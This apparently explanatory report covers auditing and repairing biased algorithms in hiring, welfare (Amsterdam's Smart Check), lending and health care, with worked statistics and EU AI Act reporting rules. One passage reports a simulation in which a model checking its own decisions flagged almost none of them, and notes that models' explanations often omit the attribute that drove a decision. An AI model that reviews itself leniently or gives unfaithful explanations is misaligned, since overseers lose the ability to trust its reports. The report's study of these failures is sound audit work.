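The fall in women's selection rate at the employer with the CV tool is a pattern that even a recruiter who read every application could easily miss. If 50 women apply each month, the tool shortlists about ten of them before the update and about six after it, a drop within normal monthly variation. The recruiter may also not remember by the next month how many women were shortlisted.

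*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians could learn from a series of cases that an AI's classification was wrong. In two experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease. The AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

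In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, regardless of how they were labelled. The physicians nevertheless gave the drug to 89 per cent of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and only 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

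The physicians' decisions made the labels look right. Because they gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 19 of those 30 would recover at those treatment rates, compared with about 14 of the others. Anyone who compared total recoveries would conclude that the AI had classified the patients well. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare only the treated patients, 70 per cent of whom recovered in each group.

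In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for one group and 47.2 for the other. They gave it to 78 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients, so they saw how only six or seven of them fared without it. The problem is worse for an employer, which has no results for the people it rejected.

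Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial. In practice, doctors know much more about their patients, and nobody told the participants whether the AI had passed any tests. Physicians might have paid more attention to the results if the researchers had described the system as experimental. The researchers also suggest that doctors with training in clinical research might do better, but they did not test this.

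People can miss a pattern even when all the examples are in front of them. In Chen, Jang and Sundar's *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), 769 members of the public saw pictures that had supposedly been used to train an AI to recognise emotions. In some versions, the happy faces were white and the unhappy faces were Black. Most participants did not notice any bias, Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports. They mostly began to notice it when they saw the AI misread Black people's expressions but not white people's. Black participants were more likely to see the problem, especially when the unhappy faces were all Black.

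This suggests that staff should look at results broken down by group rather than at raw examples. It is also a reason to include people from the affected groups among the reviewers. Brief coaching might help too. Penn State reports that a tool coaching people to write more inclusive prompts for an image generator raised their awareness of bias. But they found it more frustrating than the version without coaching, and some resented the "slap on the wrist".

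Researchers have therefore tested how well trained people spot single wrong outputs, and how well people without special training spot patterns. None of the experiments described here tested whether a course makes staff better at finding a pattern across many cases. The students in the WeAudit study said the session had raised their awareness, but nobody tested their skill.

A course on patterns would probably teach the recruiter bookkeeping more than vigilance. She would learn to record each decision with its relevant features, count the outcomes for each group and compare similar cases. With a table of these counts, the physicians could have seen that the treated patients in both groups recovered equally often. A trial would have to test whether people keep using the method months after a course.

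### What happens when reviewers have too much to do?

A trained reviewer can only find problems in the cases she has time to read. Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, simulated this with AI agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a fairly old model. Some agents assessed patients and allocated scarce hospital beds, and others audited the decisions. Arslan ran 1,152 paired tests of this set-up on features such as nationality or religion, and counted any difference in outcome as bias.

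The share of biased outcomes that an audit catches equals the share it reviews (coverage) times the share of those reviewed that the auditor recognises as biased (judgement).

| | Coverage | Judgement | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough capacity | 100% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| Overloaded | 65.6% | 85.7% | 56.2% |

Auditors missed far more bias when they could review only one case per turn, almost entirely because they reviewed fewer cases. Under that limit, adding another auditor would help more than a course that improved the auditors' judgement. Even auditors with perfect judgement would catch only 65.6 per cent of the biased outcomes.

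Arslan had expected judgement to get worse as well, as research on human auditors under time pressure suggests. The simulation can't rule this out for people, because software doesn't get tired or hungry. It is also weak evidence about AI agents, because only 70 pairs had unequal outcomes, too few to detect a moderate decline in judgement.

When the auditors' queue started with refusals and with decisions whose explanation mentioned a protected attribute, coverage rose from 65.6 to 91.7 per cent with the same capacity. The share of bias they caught rose from 56.2 to 79.2 per cent, though this increase could be due to chance (p = 0.09). In a real system, an employer should combine such a queue with a random sample, because models' explanations often omit the attribute that influenced the decision.

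Separate auditors also objected far more often than a model that checked its own work. They flagged between 7 and 62 per cent of decisions, depending on the rule they were checking, while the single model flagged well under 1 per cent of its own. A model that flags so few decisions is of little use as a reviewer, although some of the auditors' flags may have been false alarms.

### How an employer could test its own course

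Since the published evidence is thin, an employer with enough staff should run its own trial. It could randomly assign half its recruiters to take the course now and the other half to take it in three months. Before the second group starts, both groups would check the same CVs and scores, including some planted errors. Comparing their results would measure the course's effect, which a satisfaction survey cannot do.

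The test should be reasonably large. Suppose untrained recruiters catch 44 per cent of planted errors, like the experts in *EduPanel*, and the employer wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 60 per cent. By the usual power calculation, each group needs

n = 2.8² × (0.44 × 0.56 + 0.60 × 0.40)/0.16² ≈ 149 attempts to catch an error.

Even if each recruiter checks ten errors, each group needs more than 15 recruiters, because one person's answers tend to be similar. A careful recruiter, for example, may catch all ten. The set should also include many correct scores, so that the employer can measure false alarms, and several kinds of error, including some that the course did not cover.

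The employer could test pattern-finding separately by giving each recruiter the records of several hundred applicants and asking whether anything is wrong. Some sets of records should contain a planted penalty for career breaks and others should not, so that a recruiter who always reports a problem doesn't look like an expert. The exercise should end with the recruiter filing a report with whoever can suspend the tool, because finding the penalty doesn't help applicants if the recruiter tells nobody.

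## What can a team do once it has found a harm?

Suppose the recruiter's report does reach the head of recruitment, and it shows that the CV tool has shortlisted only 12 per cent of women since the update. The obvious move is to call the vendor and demand a fix. But nobody has checked the figure yet or knows what caused it, and more women apply every week. An orderly response goes roughly like this:

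| Step | What it means for the CV tool | Who needs authority |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the finding | Recount, look for duplicate or misread records, run recent CVs through both versions | An analyst with access to applications, scores and the old version |
| Judge its severity | Estimate how many women lost a place, and whether they can still get it back | A manager who did not buy the tool, with legal advice |
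| Contain it | Pause the tool, return to the old version, or read CVs by hand | Someone who can act the same day |
| Find the cause | Trace the fall to a feature, a fault or a change in who applies | The vendor's engineers, whom the contract should oblige to help |
| Choose a fix | Weigh each option's effect on all applicants | The head of recruitment, with legal advice |
| Check the fix | Test it on applications that nobody used to design it | Someone other than the people who made the fix |
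| Put matters right | Reassess the women whom the tool rejected | Someone with a budget who can reopen a vacancy |

The employer shouldn't always finish one step before starting the next. If 50 women apply each month, the fall from 20 to 12 per cent means about four fewer are shortlisted. Reading CVs by hand for two weeks takes little work, so the employer should start while the analyst is still checking the figures. A hospital would need stronger evidence before it switched off a sepsis alarm, because patients could die without the alarm.

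Each way of containing the harm has a drawback. At ten minutes per CV, reading takes about 17 hours a month for 100 CVs but more than 800 for 5,000, and tired readers have biases too. A rollback is faster, but it brings back the old version's faults, such as its low selection rate for older women. A team can also use a weak remedy while it prepares a better one, as OpenAI did when it changed ChatGPT's instructions the night before it began its rollback.

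Before anyone changes anything, the analyst should save the logs, scores, settings and, if possible, the faulty version of the model. Otherwise the team may stop the harm without learning what caused it.

### When must someone report it?

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report "serious incidents" to the national regulator. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, including laws against discrimination. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) limits reportable rights breaches to those that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

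It is unclear whether the CV tool would qualify. It still shortlists some women, and four lost places a month at one employer is a small scale. But if the vendor has 200 customers of that size, about 800 women lose a place every month. Only the vendor can total the losses across its customers, so the employer should tell the vendor even if its own figures look too small to matter.

The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the current text, which requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it has established that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have done so. The final deadline is 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. This shortens to ten days for a death, and to two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" (roughly, one that harms people's collective interests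 in several member states). The provider may send an incomplete report first, so it shouldn't wait until it knows exactly which feature was responsible. The regulator then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

The employer, as deployer, must tell the vendor immediately, which the Commission's draft defines as within 24 hours. If the vendor doesn't answer within 24 hours, the vendor's duties pass to the employer.

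One rule could conflict with containing the harm. A provider must inform the authorities before it investigates by altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The Commission's draft lists software updates, configuration changes and modified logs among the alterations to consider. A provider that rushes out a corrected version could therefore get into trouble for destroying evidence. The employer can avoid the problem by not using the tool, because that doesn't alter the system. The provider can notify the regulator and keep an untouched copy before it changes the live version.

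Sources give different dates for when these duties begin. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026, the original date for the article's chapter. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the amending law of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, therefore date the reporting duty from 2 December 2027 for hiring and the other Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Employers can reasonably plan around those later dates, and the exemption for older tools applies here too.

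The amendment also changed who receives some reports. A company that developed both a hiring tool and the general-purpose model behind it must report to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The guidance may change too. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission had not published a final version by the time the amendment became law.

### Repairing the model

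Some harms come from ordinary software faults, and fixing them doesn't require trading one group's chances against another's. If the tool scores women lower because it can't read a layout that many of them use, for example, the vendor should fix the software that reads layouts.

The screening tool in the earlier example shortlisted 600 of 1,500 applicants in group A and 150 of 500 in group B. Suppose 200 members of group B are qualified and the tool misses 40 per cent of them, compared with 20 per cent of the qualified people in group A. Repairing the tool so that it misses only 20 per cent in group B would add 40 qualified people to the shortlist and raise the group's selection rate from 30 to 38 per cent, close to group A's 40.

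When a model has learned a harmful pattern from its training data, engineers can change the data. They can add missing cases, correct wrong labels (the answers the model learns to predict), or give some cases more weight than others. Suppose a city trains a model on 100 past investigations of Western nationals and 100 of non-Western nationals. Investigators found errors in 40 of the Western cases and 60 of the non-Western cases. If errors were equally common, each group would have 50. The engineers give each Western case with an error a weight of 50/40 = 1.25, and each non-Western case with an error a weight of 50/60 = 0.83. For cases without errors, they give each Western case a weight of 0.83 and each non-Western case a weight of 1.25. The model then learns as if errors were equally common in both groups.

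However, reweighting doesn't correct wrong labels. If investigators were biased against some people, their mistaken findings stay in the data with a lower weight. If they were not biased, the model learns a wrong estimate of how common errors are. The weights also fit only the cases the engineers had, and new applicants may be different.

Deleting the protected attribute often achieves little, though it is the easiest fix to explain. Ferrara calls this approach "fairness through unawareness" and objects that other features still encode the attribute. If the vendor deletes the field for career breaks but the tool still reads the start and end dates of each job, it can calculate the breaks from those dates. Deleting the dates as well would remove useful information about experience. The employer should also keep a separate record of applicants' sex that the tool can't use, because measuring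 whether the fix worked requires it.

Engineers can instead retrain the model with a fairness constraint. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest average error. A constrained version might minimise

average error + λ × (gap in selection rates between the groups),

where λ sets how much the gap matters. At zero the model ignores the gap, and at higher values it gives up some accuracy to shrink it. The catch is that the model will close the gap in whatever way costs it least. If four-fifths of the women who apply are under 50, the CV tool could reach 20 per cent for women overall by shortlisting 25 per cent of the younger women and none of the older ones. A constraint therefore has to cover every group that the employer wants to protect, and small groups provide too little data for that.

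Vadlamani and colleagues point out that a team may not have time to retrain a deployed model. Changing how staff use the output is faster. The employer could hide the scores until recruiters have formed their own view, or have recruiters read every rejected CV that shows a career break. But both measures depend on the recruiters' judgement, and in the European Commission's experiment with professionals in hiring and banking, human oversight did not stop a biased AI from discriminating.

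### Three ways to close the same gap

A team can also leave the model alone and change the threshold, the score that an applicant needs. With a separate threshold for each group, it can produce almost any selection rates it likes. In the screening example, all three of these changes would give an impact ratio of about 1:

| | Group A | Group B | Total shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 600 (40%) | 150 (30%) | 750 |
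| Raise group B's rate to 40% | 600 (40%) | 200 (40%) | 800 |
| Equalise within 750 places | about 562 (37.5%) | about 188 (37.5%) | 750 |
| Cut group A's rate to 30% | 450 (30%) | 150 (30%) | 600 |

Raising group B's rate adds 50 places without taking any from group A, but the employer has to pay for 50 more interviews. Equalising the rates without changing the total number of places moves about 38 places from A to B. Cutting group A's rate removes 150 people from the shortlist without adding anyone from group B.

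That last option is called levelling down. The objection is that people complain about a gap because some are missing out, and levelling down doesn't help them and harms others. An audit that reports only the ratio would give a perfect result to both levelling down and the option that adds 50 places. A fairness constraint would also allow both, unless the engineers specify that no group's rate may fall.

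Levelling down isn't always wrong. If the tool had been shortlisting unqualified members of group A, the employer would have a good reason to shortlist fewer people from that group, whatever happened to group B. But because that reason is accuracy, the employer should remove the unqualified people. A higher threshold does this only if they score lower than the qualified ones.

The value of the 50 extra places also depends on the cause of the gap. If the tool misses 80 of group B's 200 qualified applicants, all 50 places could go to qualified people. But if only 125 are qualified and the tool already shortlists 100 of them, at least 25 of the places would go to unqualified applicants, who would probably fail the interview.

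The four-fifths rule requires much less than equal rates. Moving eight places from A to B would bring the impact ratio to 0.8. A team that aims only to meet the rule could therefore leave most of the gap in place.

### May an employer use different thresholds for different groups?

In the United States, a team probably cannot legally set different cut-off scores for different groups when a model scores CVs. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination, has prohibited different cut-off scores on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A court could well treat an automated CV score as such a test.

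Discarding results afterwards is also risky. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black and Hispanic ones. The city would have needed strong evidence that using the results would make it liable for disparate impact. The court left employers free to consider how to make a test fair to everyone while they are designing it.

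In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact claims low priority, and the Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 declared the old federal hiring guidelines unlawful. Applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote these claims into Title VII and agencies can't repeal a statute. Women could sue an American employer for leaving a gap alone, and men could sue it for closing the gap by using a lower threshold for women.

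European law allows more. The EU's Court of Justice has let employers favour the under-represented sex when candidates are equally qualified, provided that they assess each candidate individually, but it has rejected rules that give women priority automatically and unconditionally. A lower threshold for every woman looks more like the rules the court rejected, although lawyers could argue that an interview threshold is different because it doesn't decide who gets the job.

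Changing a rule for everyone is safer in both places. Suppose the gap comes from the deduction for career breaks. In the earlier version of the example, each group has 300 people who took a break, and the tool shortlists 20 per cent of them but 45 per cent of everyone else. If the vendor removes the deduction and the employer keeps 750 places, everyone could have a 37.5 per cent chance, with or without a break. Group A would again lose about 38 places to group B, but no one's group would affect their score. In each group, about 53 people with a break would gain a place. Among people without one, 90 in group A and 15 in group B would lose theirs. The employer can defend that result by showing that breaks don't predict how well people do the job.

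### How Amsterdam tried to repair a biased model

Amsterdam's welfare department went through nearly this whole sequence with Smart Check, a model for deciding which benefit applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of it in June 2025. The city had given them several versions of the model and agreed to run their tests on its data.

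The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes the main story, more than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. An investigator could demand bank records or visit an applicant's home, and an investigation could delay payments. Officials hoped the model would lead to fewer people being investigated, find a larger share of real errors, and be less biased than caseworkers.

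The city took more care than most. The model used 15 features, such as a person's assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and consulted its data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte. It also consulted a council of benefit recipients and advocates, which wanted the project stopped. The council argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

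The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, so the model could learn the investigators' prejudices. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* also notes that more than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the people on benefits.

The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the cases that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results depended heavily on the measure:

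| First version of Smart Check | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city had chosen to measure bias by the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, they were 70 per cent more likely to be flagged. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong, so someone who looked only at the flagged cases could have concluded that the model was biased against the Dutch.

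People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers had roughly the opposite bias, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data by Western and non-Western nationality, as described above. In tests on past cases, the difference between these two groups almost disappeared. The city's internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the reweighting left the bias against men in place. It also widened a gap that the city had not checked, between full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and other people. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised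 the city informally, had similarly warned that balancing the results for migrants overall could still leave migrant women worse off.

The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time women were 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at identifying which applications deserved investigation.

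Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to the training data, where errors were so common that the model overpredicted them among ordinary applicants. The threshold was therefore too low for these applicants, and the city could have raised it. Nobody has convincingly explained why the bias changed direction. The reweighting may have overcorrected once the model was applied to a different mix of people, but the city reweighted by nationality, which doesn't obviously explain the change between men and women.

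Chance may have played a part. If the model had wrongly flagged 20 per cent of 800 men and 24.4 per cent of 800 women, the z-score would be about 2.1, which is only just significant. If both rates were half as high, it would be 1.4, which is not significant. The journalists also had to rely on the city's calculations, and the city could not reproduce all of its earlier results. The accounts differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot. They did according to the Pulitzer Center's version, but according to Lighthouse Reports the model had fully replaced them, which left the city with no direct comparison.

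The project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but its manager, Paul de Koning, acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say it was not discriminating. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

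Stopping was defensible, since the model was neither fairer nor clearly better than the people it was meant to replace. But Amsterdam then went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that going back was also a decision. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times. An organisation that withdraws a model should apply the same tests to whatever replaces it.

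The city could also have kept testing without harming applicants, by letting the corrected model score new applications while caseworkers made all the decisions. It had done much the same with the first version. A few more months of this might have revealed the reversed bias before it led to anyone being investigated.

### How much fresh data does a fix need?

Smart Check looked fair on past cases and unfair on new ones, so a team should test its fix on applications that arrived after it designed the fix. Unfortunately, it takes more data to show that a gap has gone than to find a large one. Suppose the corrected CV tool shortlists exactly 20 per cent of both women and men. To rule out a remaining gap of 5 points, the 95 per cent interval has to be narrower than 5 points on either side:

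1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8/n) < 0.05, so n must be at least 492 in each group.

At 50 applications from women a month, this takes about ten months. The employer can learn something much sooner by running the same recent CVs through the old, faulty and corrected versions, and by testing pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break. It should then keep counting, and check the groups that the fix was not designed to help, which in Amsterdam included parents.

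### Instructions or internal edits?

Employers that use a language model to assess CVs usually can't retrain it, so they are likely to try instructing it to ignore race and sex. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) compared such instructions with changes inside the model. The instructions had seemed to work in simpler tests but failed once the hiring task included realistic context. In every model and scenario tested, any bias that appeared favoured Black candidates over white candidates and women over men.

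The alternative relies on how a language model represents what it reads. Inside the model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. CVs under women's names tend to lie further along a certain direction than CVs under men's names. Researchers can find that direction by comparing the two sets, then move every CV to the same neutral position along it while the model is working. In symbols, if h is the point, v is the direction (with length 1) and m is the neutral position, the edit replaces h with

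h − (h · v)v + mv.

If women's CVs average 7 along the direction and men's average 3, the edit might set every CV to 5. It leaves the rest of the model's representation of each CV unchanged. This should make it harder for the model to use the applicant's sex, even if the text still reveals it.

Karvonen and Marks found the directions for race and sex using a simple set of artificial examples, and the edits still worked in the realistic hiring tasks. The remaining bias was typically below 1 per cent and always below 2.5 per cent, and the models largely kept their performance. The edits worked much better than the instructions, but a 2.5-percentage-point difference in interview rates would still mean 25 fewer interviews per 1,000 CVs from the disadvantaged group.

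Most employers can't use this method themselves, because it requires access to the model's internal workings. They would need a model that they run on their own computers, or a vendor willing to make the edit. The method also addresses only direct discrimination. If the model marks down everyone with a career break, a man and a woman with the same break may now get the same score, but the model will still mark down more women than men.

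The models in the study are also from 2025 or earlier. Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models and found no significant differences between groups, so an employer should first check whether its model has a bias that needs correcting. If it does, the employer can try simple remedies, such as adding an instruction or removing names from CVs, but it should test them with the full job description and the other material the model receives in real use.

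### What about the people already harmed?

Correcting the CV tool helps the next applicants, but not the women it has already rejected. The employer should look for them itself, since most won't know that an update to the tool is why they didn't get an interview. It can only do this if it has kept their applications and scores, which is another reason to keep logs for longer than the six-month minimum.

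Suppose 100 women applied in the two months after the update. The faulty version shortlisted 12, and the old version would have shortlisted 19. If only ten women are on both lists, nine lost a place and two gained one. The analyst therefore has to compare the lists name by name, because subtracting the totals would give only seven lost places. The employer should let the two women keep their places, since the mistake wasn't theirs, and should also reassess any men whom the faulty version penalised for a career break.

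If the job is still open, the employer can interview the people it missed. If the job has been filled, the employer can offer them an interview for the next suitable vacancy or compensation for the lost chance. Writing to applicants may invite claims, as legal staff may warn, but people who are never told can't challenge the decision, and an employer that knew and kept quiet will look much worse if the facts come out later.

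European courts have leaned towards levelling up for people already affected. Austrian law gave a paid Good Friday holiday only to members of certain churches, and in 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that employers had to offer the same benefit to other workers until the legislature restored equal treatment. The ruling suggests that an employer can't remedy past discrimination just by treating everyone equally badly from now on, though it doesn't mean that every rejected applicant has a right to an interview.

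The harm from a welfare error grows while the authorities delay correcting it. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, partly because of an algorithm that created risk profiles. Many fell into debt, and some into poverty. Returning the money to parents would not by itself undo the effects of that debt. An agency that discovers such an error should therefore suspend debt collection at once, without waiting to work out what it owes each family.

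It should also remove the false accusations from people's files and tell any other agency that received them. Otherwise another official may treat an old flag as a reason for suspicion, or engineers may use it to train the next model.

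## What can these audits not detect?

More data and better staff help audit teams find some faults they would otherwise miss because subgroups are very small, ethnicity is unrecorded or reviewers are inattentive. But even an excellent team will miss some faults because the evidence was never recorded or somebody else controls it.

### The people the model turned away

A lender only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. Some of the applicants it refuses would have repaid, but no record shows which ones or how many. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

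The approved applicants are a poor guide to the rest, because the lender chose them for looking safe. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Of 39,579 applicants whom Monedo accepted in the usual way, 39 per cent fell behind on repayments for at least three months in a row. The rate was 66 per cent among 1,967 applications that Monedo approved at random, including some it would normally have refused.

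Random approvals let a lender estimate how many of the applicants it refuses would repay. Monedo usually accepted 20 to 40 per cent of applicants. At a rate of 30 per cent, it would accept 30 out of 100 applicants and refuse 70. Based on the random sample, about 34 of the 100 would repay. About 18 of those are among the 30 accepted, which leaves roughly 16 among the 70 refused. This calculation is rough, and it requires the random approvals.

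The drawback is that about 1,300 of the random loans went bad, which loses the lender money and may leave borrowers with debts they can't manage. An employer can do something similar more cheaply by interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants its tool rejected.

Lenders that don't want to approve loans at random often guess whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. The crudest guess is that all of them would have defaulted. When Kozodoi and colleagues trained a model on that assumption and tested it on the random sample, 31 per cent of the applicants it would accept were bad, compared with 24 per cent for a model that ignored the refused applicants. Their own method reduced this to 22 per cent. They concluded that guessing has modest potential for improving a model, and that lenders would gain more from correcting their estimates of how well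 the model works.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes another approach, which uses disagreements between human decision-makers. If one loan officer approves 60 per cent of applicants and a colleague approves 75 per cent of similar ones, the colleague's extra loans show how often borderline applicants repay. This works only if applicants are assigned to the two officers more or less at random, and it can't show whether applicants whom every officer refuses would have repaid.

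A fairness test that examines only the loans a lender made can miss unfair refusals. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compared the profits on 79,251 loans from an American online lending platform. If interest rates correctly reflect risk, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. Loans to women returned 9.1 per cent a year and loans to men 8.3 per cent, which suggests that women paid too much for their level of risk. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 per cent, less than loans to any other racial group in the study, which suggests that they paid too little. But as Coots and colleagues point out, a lender could refuse some minority applicants for no good reason, offer fair terms to the others, and still pass this test.

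### Estimating accuracy before the outcomes arrive

Even for approved applicants, outcomes can take months to appear. Researchers have therefore developed methods that estimate a model's current accuracy from its inputs and predictions alone. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that no such method can work in every situation, so any estimate depends on an assumption about how the data changed.

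Suppose a model predicts that everyone with low savings will default and everyone else will repay. In last year's data, 200 of every 1,000 customers had low savings, and 60 per cent of them defaulted, compared with 5 per cent of the other 800. The model was right about 120 + 760 = 880 people, or 88 per cent. This month, 400 of every 1,000 customers have low savings on record. The table shows two possible explanations for the increase.

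| | Customers really have less saved | A data fault recorded 200 people's savings as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Low savings on record | 400 | 400 |
| of whom will default | 240 | 130 |
| Higher savings on record | 600 | 600 |
| of whom will repay | 570 | 570 |
| Model's accuracy | 81% | 70% |

The recorded savings are the same in both columns, so studying them more closely won't show which explanation is right. A recession could produce another answer, because people with the same savings might then default more often.

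Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, showed that estimates of a model's performance can be far off when they assume the wrong cause for a change in the data. They tested a model that predicted which subscribers would leave a music streaming service, and scored its performance from 0 to 1. One common method assumes that the customers have changed. Its estimate of the model's score was off by 0.01 when that was true, but by 0.16 when a simulated data fault had set half the activity records to zero. Another method assumes that only the records have changed. Its estimate was off by 0.05 after the data fault and by 0.41 after a real change in customer behaviour. When both changes happened at once, both methods were less accurate than assuming that the model's performance had stayed the same.

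Leest and colleagues recommend logging each step that prepares the data. Engineers can then see which step failed, reproduce the failure on old records with known outcomes, and measure the damage. This method generally improved the estimates in their experiments, but it works only for logged steps. When the real outcomes arrive, the team should compare them with its earlier estimates, although by then the vendor may have replaced the model.

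### When the outcome is the wrong yardstick

A team can know the outcome for every person and still judge the model against the wrong measure. The best-known case is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

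The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest need, but it predicted how much they would cost. Black patients received less treatment than equally ill white patients, so they cost less and got lower scores. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

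A routine audit could easily have missed this. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the algorithm was well calibrated for cost. Black patients had 58 per cent more active illnesses than white patients but cost only 12 per cent more. Their scores were slightly higher on average (the 52nd percentile against the 50th), so someone who compared only the averages might have thought that the algorithm favoured them. The researchers could see the problem because they had diagnoses and laboratory results as well as bills.

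Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the researchers took their findings to the algorithm's manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they tried a new version that predicted a combination of health and cost. This reduced the bias by 84 per cent according to HealthExec, or 86 per cent according to Chicago Booth. Within days of the study's publication, New York regulators called on UnitedHealth Group, the company behind the algorithm, to stop using it or show that there was no problem. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reported that UnitedHealth defended the product.

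The CV tool could have the same kind of flaw. If the vendor trained it to predict managers' ratings of employees, it could predict them perfectly and still pass on the managers' bias. The employer should ask the vendor exactly what the tool predicts, then compare its scores with a different measure of ability, such as work samples that assessors grade without seeing names. The two could agree because they share a flaw, but the comparison is still much more informative than checking the tool against managers' ratings again.

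### Faults that occur once in 10,000 cases

Suppose the CV tool badly misreads one application in 10,000. If the vendor's customers receive a million applications a year, this happens to 100 people. A reviewer who checks 500 random records has only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing even one such case:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^500 ≈ 0.049.

She would have to check about 30,000 records to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

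If a tool failed in 0.6 per cent of cases, a random sample of 500 records would contain no failures only about 5 per cent of the time (0.994^500 ≈ 0.05). An auditor who finds none in such a sample can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.6 per cent. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of records. But among a million applications, a rate just below 0.6 per cent would still mean nearly 6,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure she sees. If she recognises only half of them, the limit doubles to 1.2 per cent.

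A team is more likely to find failures if it samples more heavily from groups where it expects them. Suppose 100,000 applicant records contain ten failures, and eight of these are among the 1,000 applicants who trained abroad. A random sample of 500 records would have about a 5 per cent chance of including a failure. If the team instead reviews the records of 400 applicants who trained abroad and 100 others, the chance rises to about 98 per cent.

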